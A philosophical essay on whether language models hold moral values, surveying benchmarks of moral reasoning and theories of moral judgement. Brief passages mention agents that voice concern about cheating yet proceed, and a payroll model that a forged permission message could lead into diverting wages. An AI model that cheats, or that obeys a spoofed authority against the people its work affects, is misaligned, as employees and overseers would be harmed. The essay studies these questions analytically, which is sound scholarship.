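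Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning morally or reproducing moral reasoning from its training text. For example, *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) reports that GPT-4 reasoned at the level of graduate students on a test based on Kohlberg's stages. A score on a well-known test can't show whether GPT-4 had seen many examples of such reasoning in training or whether the ability had emerged in some other way, a question the study itself raises.

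Haas and colleagues propose several remedies. One is to write new questions that can't have been in a model's training data and that it can't answer by predicting what people want to hear. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation few people are likely to have written about. Another remedy is to repeat each question in different formats, because models have sometimes reversed their answers when asked for a brief reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

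A third remedy is to vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of a case. Most people think it is wrong to lie to one's spouse, but not if the lie conceals a surprise party. It makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's verdict should therefore change when the surprise party is added, but not when the day is changed. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it shows what a verdict depends on, not just how good it sounds.

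Haas and colleagues also raise a problem about pluralism, which the two accounts of their paper describe differently. In UAB Reporter's version, standards vary between cultures, so researchers may need separate tests for different parts of the world. In Freire and colleagues' version, a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. Only the second problem is relevant to whether the model has values of its own.

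May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it. A model that has learned which details excuse a lie, and applies this correctly to lies nobody has described before, is responding to those details, just as a child who copies out worked sums and can then do new ones is no longer copying. A sceptic could object that no test will ever be enough, because a model could learn from text which details matter and reproduce that too. But people also learn this partly from what others tell them.

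Training a network only to predict can produce more than surface imitation. Freire and colleagues describe a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered the representation, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues rightly add that finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it appropriately. Models also may not represent wrongness as clearly as this one represented the board.

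### What tests of moral reasoning have found

Most published tests can't distinguish competence from performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical abilities of language models. All but one score the models' verdicts, and 75% compare those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 48% require justifications, and only 4% test whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. Only one paper tests what Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what matters morally from raw information.

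In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure moral competence. They asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs.

On 12 cases from published research, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features. On that task, judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a person's about 58% of the time (a log-odds advantage of 0.33). Kilov and colleagues then used 12 new cases, with irrelevant details added and loaded words such as "steal" removed. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell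 furthest, from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%.

This looks like what the copying objection predicts, but the new cases were also presented differently from the old ones, so we can't tell whether the models had relied on memory or on verbal cues. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, perhaps because they are no better at this, or perhaps because the judges couldn't recognise a better answer. The models tested are also old now.

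Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral reasoning, that neither a model's size nor its results in maths, code and science predict how well it reasons about moral problems. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning, as one might expect from systems that had learned to sound inoffensive.

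Zhu and Lazar dispute the pessimistic reading. They point out that models had to write an open-ended analysis while philosophers wrote the marking scheme, so nobody had compared the two on the same task. When models wrote schemes as well, these covered most of what the philosophers' schemes contained:

| Model | Share of the philosophers' scheme covered by the model's own scheme | Score for an open-ended analysis |
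|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. After they used models to rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

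Zhu and Lazar are probably right that the original scores underestimated the models, but the new scores may not measure much. A general criterion is easier to meet than a specific one. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% after the rewriting, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the scores are accurate, either small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones or the test has become too easy to separate them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

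Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*, which are more sceptical. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, he says current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. That claim is compatible with doubts about particular tests, and it is about skill, not whether the skill governs a model's verdicts.

There is some evidence that the abstract values older models stated did not guide their judgments about concrete cases. MINT Lab describes a study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered both a questionnaire about abstract moral values and questions about concrete cases. The abstract answers explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the concrete ones, compared with 17% to 38% for people. MINT Lab also describes a study by Keenan Samway and colleagues, which found that models appealed more to duties when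 they reasoned before a verdict and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards. If a model's reasons change depending on when it gives them, its explanation may not give the reason that produced the verdict. People also often invent reasons afterwards, so this alone wouldn't disqualify a model from having values of its own.

### Learning the value or the style

A model can give the right verdicts throughout training and still learn the wrong lesson. If every harmless answer that raters approved was also polite, the model might have learned to avoid harm or only to be polite. The Deep Value Benchmark deliberately creates this ambiguity and then removes it.

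First, the model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between AI systems. In each example, a moral or social value goes with a superficial feature. The user might always choose a system that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that pursues justice and speaks informally. The model then has to predict what the same user will choose when the pairing is reversed:

| Stage | First option | Second option |
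|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal (the user always picks this) | Pursues justice, informal |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal | Pursues justice, formal |

A model follows the value if it predicts the first option in the test and the style if it predicts the second. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so guessing would give 0.50.

Nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value, the average rose only to 0.33. Asking them to reason first lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the superficial features.

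These results concern what models infer about a user, not what the models themselves value. The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that predicts the formal option hasn't made a logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could match the options to the values when they knew which value the user preferred, but they don't report how well people infer that preference. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

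Still, the experiment shows how the copying objection could be true of a well-behaved model. Human ratings mix moral values with style, and a model that tends to learn surface features might pick up the style. Researchers could test whether this happens in training by rewarding one copy of a model for answers that are both harmless and formal, then checking whether it gives a stalker formal instructions or a worried parent informal advice. A second copy, trained on harmless but informal answers, would show how much of the result came from a general bias toward formality.

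### What chimpanzees lack

Joyce thinks that chimpanzees don't make moral judgements because they lack moral language. The chimpanzee Puist may have been furious with Luit for failing to help her, but on Joyce's view she couldn't have judged that he had violated a standard. A language model, by contrast, has an extensive moral vocabulary but may feel no fury or attachment to others.

Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that fits this case. An intelligent octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of them. It can keep up a plausible conversation until a reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. Suppose the other person confesses to eating food the two had agreed to share, and the octopus replies, "How could you?" Those may be exactly the right words, but we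 would hesitate to say that the octopus condemned her.

Joyce argues that language is necessary for moral judgement, but not that it is sufficient. His reason for excluding chimpanzees, that they lack language, therefore doesn't apply to a model, but using the word "wrong" correctly isn't enough to show that a model makes moral judgements. Linguistic convention might let a model's sentence express disapproval, as Joyce requires, but it can't make the model disapprove of anything.

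If disapproval has to be felt, we may never be able to tell whether a model has it. If it is enough for some state to function as disapproval, as Lu's approach suggests, we can look for its effects. Unlike the octopus, a model working as an agent can often inspect the situation it is talking about and act on it. Suppose such an agent is sorting a company's files and finds one employee's plan to cheat another, and nobody has asked for its opinion. If it becomes less willing to help with the plan, and willing again when it learns that the two are rehearsing a play, something in it is responding to a reason and playing part of the role that anger played for Puist.

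## How many criteria must be met

An agent that becomes less willing to help with a fraud has something that works like disapproval. But it might drop its objection if a manager approved the plan, or not see the fraudster as deserving blame. Whether this disapproval counts as moral depends on how many criteria a moral judgement must meet, and philosophers have given at least four kinds of answer.

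Hare's answer is the strictest, since he expected a moral judgement to be prescriptive, universalizable and overriding. Joyce is more lenient, since he allows that the concept is partly indeterminate and doesn't require every feature on his list. On his view, "moral" is a cluster concept, like "game". Most games have rules, a winner and more than one player, but patience needs only one player and catch has no winner. Anything with enough of these features is a game, though nobody can say exactly how many are enough.

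Other philosophers treat some features of morality as core and the rest as typical, much as ancestry makes something a bird while flight is only typical of birds. Warnock came close to this view. He put the topic of human happiness at the centre of morality and thought the other features followed from it. Finally, "moral" might come in degrees, like "tall", so that one judgement could be more of a moral judgement than another without any line between moral and non-moral.

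People can choose a rule about how many criteria must be met because it gives the verdict they want. Singer remarks that someone could set the standard so high that nothing a chimpanzee did would count as evidence of a moral sense. Someone could do the same to language models, or set the standard so low that a spam filter would meet it. The rule therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on which animals or systems pass.

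### Kumar's natural kind

Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, tries to supply one by treating the question as scientific. A natural kind is a category that supports scientific generalisations, as gold and tigers do. Kumar thinks moral judgement is such a kind because it helps explain when people cooperate and punish, and even how they reason about other matters, such as whether somebody acted intentionally. On his theory, to judge an act morally wrong is to think of its wrongness as having four features:

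- **Serious:** it matters more than a breach of convention, and tends to override other considerations.
- **General:** the act would also be wrong in other places and at other times.
- **Authority-independent:** nobody can make the act right by permitting it.
- **Objective:** if two people disagree about the act, at least one of them is mistaken.

For Kumar, a typical moral judgement has all four features, and an atypical one has three. He describes judgements with only one or two as borderline cases in one passage and as not moral in another.

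None of the four features logically implies the others. Kumar thinks they form a single kind because they reinforce one another, a relation that the philosopher Richard Boyd called homeostasis. A tiger usually has stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, and common descent keeps these features together, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Similarly, a judgement can lack one of the four features and still be moral, as long as something in human psychology normally keeps the four together.

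Kumar's best evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologist Judith Smetana. She told young children that an action with a nonsense name, such as "piggling", was wrong both at home and at school. The children tended to infer that piggling was seriously wrong and that an authority couldn't make it all right. They didn't know what piggling was, so they can't have been thinking about somebody getting hurt.

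Kumar also cites the 1995 finding that psychopaths fail to separate moral from conventional wrongs on several features at once, though the larger study of 2012 weakens that evidence. To explain what holds the features together, he borrows Shaun Nichols's suggestion that emotion binds them during childhood. This would explain why people who develop psychopathic traits after brain damage in adulthood can still tell morality from convention, since they acquired the distinction while their emotions were intact.

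Kelly, Stich and their colleagues doubt that the features cluster at all. In one of their examples, people thought that it is seriously wrong for naval officers to whip sailors today but that it was acceptable three hundred years ago. Kumar replies that people may accept a general rule against whipping but think the need for discipline once outweighed it. He adds that a moral rule need only be more general than a convention, not universal. His main point is that a few cases chosen because they have some of the features but not others can't show that most cases are like that.

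The last reply is fair, but it applies equally to much of the evidence on Kumar's side, which comes from cases that researchers chose as obviously moral or obviously conventional. The reply about discipline is riskier, because if every judgement that fails to generalise could still rest on a general rule that something else outweighed, it is hard to see what evidence would count against generality.

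Kumar makes a similar concession about objectivity. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues told people in the United States and Singapore about a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. They then asked whether someone who disagreed with the participants about the killing must be mistaken. Participants were less inclined to say so if that person belonged to a remote warrior culture, and even less inclined if the person was an alien. Kumar concludes that people think of morality as objective among similar groups, and still think of it as more objective than etiquette.

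Seriousness is the least convincing of the four criteria. Anna's faint disapproval of a colleague's small lie might be general, authority-independent and objective without being serious. Kumar's theory would class it as atypical, though it is a very ordinary moral judgement.

### Whether the features would hang together in a model

A language model had no childhood in which emotion could link these features, but it could have learned from text that they go together. People who write about cruelty tend to treat it as serious, condemn it in other countries too, and reject a dictator's permission as an excuse. A model trained on such writing would probably predict that the features occur together, as the children Smetana studied did.

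Later training might then separate the four features. Suppose a developer penalises a model heavily for revealing its hidden instructions, and the model comes to treat revealing them as a grave matter. It may still think that the developer could permit it tomorrow and that other companies' models may reveal theirs. Training would have made the judgement serious without giving it the other three features. On Kumar's theory, such a judgement in a person would tend to gain the missing features or lose its seriousness, but a model might hold it indefinitely.

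A researcher could measure clustering by having a model judge 160 different acts for each feature. Suppose each feature is present in half of the judgements. If the features were independent, the expected number of acts with all four would be

160 × (1/2)⁴ = 10

and another ten would have none. If 60 acts had all four and 60 had none, the features would clearly cluster. The acts would have to include plenty of awkward cases, such as spanking, burial rules and white lies, because a list made up of murders and dress codes would produce clusters whatever the model was like.

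Homeostasis requires the features to support one another when something disturbs them, as well as to cluster. The researcher could train a copy of the model on documents in which a respected committee has the power to permit eavesdropping, then ask it how serious eavesdropping is and whether it is wrong in other countries. If those judgements weakened along with the judgement about permission, or if the model went back to denying that a committee could permit eavesdropping, the features would be supporting one another. If only the judgement about permission changed, they would be separate habits that the model happened to learn from the same books.

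If a model failed this test, some of its judgements could still be moral, because individual judgements could still have all four features. But we could no longer infer the features we hadn't tested from those we had, and being able to do so is the main practical advantage of a natural kind.

### Doubts about whether there is a kind

Stich suspects that Joyce's definition fits only recent Western and Western-influenced cultures, and he also doubts the research that Kumar relies on. In his comments on Joyce, he calls the moral/conventional distinction, as Turiel and his followers describe it, a myth. Kumar reads much of the same research and concludes that nearly everyone draws the distinction. He thinks the cultures that seem to be exceptions draw it in a different place, treating as moral what others treat as convention.

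If Stich is right, a language model might meet Joyce's definition more easily than an ancient Mesopotamian would, because most of the model's training text comes from cultures where Joyce's kind of judgement is common. Passing would then show that the model judges as modern Westerners do. That is worth knowing, but pass or fail, the result wouldn't show whether the model belongs to a category that includes all human beings.

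In *Are There “Moral” Judgments?*, Sackris and Larsen (2023) argue that no account separates moral judgements from other judgements. They expect a definition to name something that all moral judgements share and other judgements lack, and they reject three candidates.

One candidate criterion is content. Sackris and Larsen object that people have moralised almost everything, including diet and sex. A defender might reply that "moral", like "bald", has clear cases and a vague boundary. Sackris and Larsen answer that people disagree even about the clear cases, since some who took part in genocide considered it virtuous. But that disagreement is about whether genocide is wrong. A perpetrator who calls it a duty is making a moral judgement in the descriptive sense, as is a survivor who calls it a crime, so the example gives no reason to doubt that genocide is a clear case.

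Another candidate is a distinctive process in the brain. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people who were considering whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Areas associated with emotion were more active when this meant pushing someone off a bridge, and areas associated with reasoning were more active when it meant flipping a distant switch. Greene later concluded that moral judgement is not a natural kind at the cognitive level. Sackris and Larsen concede that different processes can still produce similar results. This evidence is mildly encouraging for language models, because if human moral judgements share no single process, a model can't be disqualified merely for lacking the human process.

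The remaining candidate is Kumar's cluster, against which they offer counterexamples. Some are judgements that have the four features but aren't moral:

- Galileo's judgement that the Earth goes round the Sun was serious, general, authority-independent and objective. However, Kumar is describing ways in which people think of something as wrong, right, good or bad, and Galileo wasn't evaluating the Earth.
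- A four-year-old will say that nobody should touch a hot stove, in any country and whatever a grown-up says. This is a better example because it does concern what people should do. Kumar can answer that morality governs how people treat each other, but he then needs a requirement about subject matter as well as his four features.

Others are moral judgements that supposedly lack several features:

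- "You shouldn't smoke" may rest entirely on a health official's warning, and few people who say it knock the cigarette out of a smoker's hand. But the official supplies evidence that smoking is harmful and doesn't make it harmful by announcing it. The remark is also usually advice, as Joyce noted.
- A Mormon may avoid hot drinks on the authority of Joseph Smith, the church's founder, and still have one occasionally without thinking it a grave matter. If we count that rule as moral, it is a real problem for Kumar.

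Sackris and Larsen demand too much of Kumar's account when they treat one missing feature as a refutation, because he never said that all four were necessary. But they are right to ask what would refute his account, since he doesn't settle what follows when two features are missing.

They would keep the phrase "moral judgement" but drop the assumption that it names a distinct type of judgement. The word "vegetable" is similar. Botanists have no such category, and the word covers roots, leaves, fruits and, for many cooks, mushrooms. People can still ask for vegetables and get what they want, but nobody would learn more about a mushroom by investigating whether it was really a vegetable.

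If moral judgement is like that, then once we know which features a model's values have, there is no further fact about whether they are moral. We can still ask about each feature, such as whether a model would keep objecting to stalking if its developer permitted it, and that question has an answer even if moral judgements don't form a distinct kind.

### A worked example

As an illustration, the table below applies eight criteria to an imaginary deployed model. The evidence comes from many models, some now old, and another reader could reasonably change several entries.

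| Criterion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Met | Models mostly reserve "wrong" for acts that hurt, cheat or coerce |
| Motivation | Partly met | Some agents rarely cheat, but others voice a concern about cheating and go ahead |
| Universalizability | Partly met | Verdicts on very different acts are fairly stable, but the order or labels of the options can reverse close ones |
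| Desert | Partly met | Models assign blame, accept excuses and pay to punish, but no study separates desert from deterrence |
| Impartiality | Not met | Most models tested rank lives unequally in forced choices |
| Inescapability | Untested | Researchers have not varied what the wrongdoer wants |
| Authority-independence | Untested | Researchers have not asked Turiel's question about permission |
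| Practical authority | Untested | Researchers have not asked whether a wrongdoer with no wish to stop has a reason to |

To count a cluster, we can give one point for each criterion met and half a point for each one partly met. With *m* criteria met, *p* partly met and *u* untested, the score lies somewhere between

*m* + *p*/2 and *m* + *p*/2 + *u*

which here means between 2.5 and 5.5 out of eight. Suppose the cluster rule requires five points. A core rule might instead require only subject matter, inescapability and authority-independence. The verdicts then depend on how the missing tests turn out:

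| Counting rule | The model passes all three tests | It passes all but practical authority | It fails all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion is necessary | Not moral | Not moral | Not moral |
| At least five points out of eight | Moral (5.5) | Not moral (4.5) | Not moral (2.5) |
| The core is enough | Moral | Moral | Not moral |

The model in the middle column condemns cruelty but, like Foot in 1972, denies that everyone has a reason to avoid it. A threshold of five points is too high here because it would class Foot's condemnation as non-moral. A threshold of four and a half would count it as moral, but we would be choosing that number only to get the answer we wanted, since nothing about cluster concepts supports it.

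The result under the strict rule is the same in every column because the model isn't impartial. The rule would also exclude most people who condemn murder, because they aren't impartial either. Dropping impartiality from the list would change the model's result only if partly meeting a criterion were enough.

Someone who thinks "moral" comes in degrees could report the scores as percentages (69%, 56% and 31%). These are less informative than they look, because they depend on how the criteria are divided. If we merged motivation and practical authority into one partly met criterion, the model in the middle column would score 4.5 out of seven, and its percentage would rise from 56% to 64% even though the model hadn't changed.

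Kumar's rule would need different rows, for seriousness, generality, authority-independence and objectivity. Models rate cruelty as much more serious than bad manners, but nobody seems to have tested whether they treat it as general, authority-independent and objective in his sense. The imaginary model therefore has one of the four features and would need two more to make even atypical moral judgements.

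The core rule seems the best of the three. It includes Clara, the prison governor who rejects desert, and the tribe that protects only its own members, while excluding the snob's views on shoes and a trained aversion to lists. It also makes the verdict depend on two experiments that researchers could run fairly cheaply. But if the core is chosen because it sorts familiar examples correctly, its merit depends on the choice of examples, and someone who thinks a taboo with no apparent purpose is a moral rule will want a different core.

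### What the label is for

*Morality and Rationality* describes a dispute in which two sides used "morality" for different things. One side meant socially established norms of behaviour and was willing to count animals as moral agents, while the other meant something that depends on the normative force of reason, which probably only humans have. Both phenomena are worth studying, but using one word for both caused confusion. The same could easily happen with language models, because people have different reasons for asking whether a model has moral values.

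Suppose Ben asks a model whether he may read his daughter's diary. He needs an adviser who notices that she has an interest in privacy, asks whether he has grounds to fear for her safety, and doesn't approve just because he clearly wants to read it. The criteria of subject matter and inescapability are therefore important here. Motivation matters much less, because a model that takes shortcuts in programming could still advise him well, just as an ethicist who eats meat can explain what is wrong with eating it.

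A company that lets a model run its payroll mainly wants to know what the model will do, and the model's record in similar work is usually a better guide to that than the word "moral". Authority-independence still matters, because a thief may pose as the finance director. A model that objects to diverting wages only because a rule forbids it may comply once a convincing message lifts the rule. If it objects because employees would lose their pay, that reason still applies despite the forged permission.

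Blame requires more than either. If the payroll model did steal, blaming it would make sense only if it could understand that it had done wrong and the values behind the theft were in some sense its own. Meeting every criterion in the table might not be enough, since a child who makes moral judgements isn't fully responsible for what she does. Wrongly blaming the model could also hurt the employees, because the company would have less reason to compensate them.

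Brophy avoids the question of blame by assuming that language models are not moral agents, and suggests that responsibility probably lies collectively with designers, companies and regulators. He asks instead when a model is fit to make decisions that affect people. His answer is that it must reliably approximate what a human moral agent would do, and he breaks this down into ten criteria:

| Criterion | What the system must do | How Brophy would assess it |
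|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses | Expert panels and varied dilemmas |
| Context sensitivity | Respond to the relevant details of a situation | The same dilemmas, scored for fit |
| Normative integrity | Keep to defined values and resist bias | Audits and stress tests |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement | Ambiguous questions |
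| Systemic resilience | Behave well under attack | Deliberate attempts to subvert it |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | Results on other criteria, plus user surveys |
| Corrigibility | Change in response to correction | Speed and effect of retraining |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | Clarity and usefulness of its stated reasoning |
| Functional autonomy | Do complex tasks without constant oversight | Tasks completed within ethical limits |
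| Moral imagination | Handle new cases well and question bad norms | Creative responses to unfamiliar problems |

Few of these criteria are marks of moral judgement, and some could conflict with those marks. A model that meets the standard of metaethical awareness will say that thoughtful people disagree about euthanasia, which might lower its score for objectivity on Kumar's list. The conflict is mild, because people also treat contested moral questions as less objective than settled ones. But a developer who rewarded a model for acknowledging disagreement on too many questions could end up with one that was equally even-handed about the cat traps. Simply counting how many of these criteria a model meets would also be unsuitable, because trustworthiness depends on several of the others, which would be counted twice.

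Brophy expects the objection that such a system only fakes morality. He accepts the comparison with an actor who portrays virtue without having any, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He calls a good explanation produced after the decision a "sound confabulation", meaning that it justifies the decision but may not reveal what caused it.

This is a sensible standard for decisions that someone can check. One of Brophy's examples is a driverless bus that waits longer for a passenger in a wheelchair. The passenger gets on safely whether or not the bus has any values, and a sound explanation lets the operator judge whether the wait was justified. But a system that only performs morality is reliable only in the situations it has been prepared for. To predict what the bus will do in an untested situation, the operator needs to know what its decisions depend on, and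 a confabulated explanation can't provide that. So the difference between moral performance and moral competence matters for deployment too, even if moral agency doesn't.

In a 2025 paper, LaCroix and Luccioni propose dropping the language of ethics and speaking only of an AI system's values. They argue that nobody can build a benchmark to measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so an ethical benchmark presupposes that there are moral facts and that researchers know them. The Moral Machine, for example, records what people say they want a self-driving car to do, which may not be what it ought to do. A manufacturer whose car matched those answers could advertise it as more ethical than its rivals, even though the test measured only agreement with a survey.

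LaCroix and Luccioni think the term "values" avoids this problem because values are clearly relative to somebody. Anyone who says a system is aligned with values has to explain which values and whose. That is good advice for developers, whose claims about ethical AI often specify neither.

LaCroix and Luccioni object to using "ethical" to mean morally correct. Their argument doesn't affect the descriptive sense of the word, because a researcher can find out whether a model would still object to stalking if it were permitted without knowing any moral facts. They consider the reply that a computer can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns although unicorns don't exist, and reject it because the pictures are real, while survey answers only stand in for moral facts. The comparison works for the descriptive question, because moral codes are as real as pictures of unicorns, and people can learn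 to recognise a code even if every judgement in it is false.

Using only the word "values" would also hide a difference that users care about. A developer could truthfully say that its model values both short paragraphs and the safety of stalking victims, that both values came from its staff, and that the model acts on both consistently. A woman whose ex-husband uses the model would still want to know whether changing its instructions could remove its concern for her safety as easily as its preference for short paragraphs.
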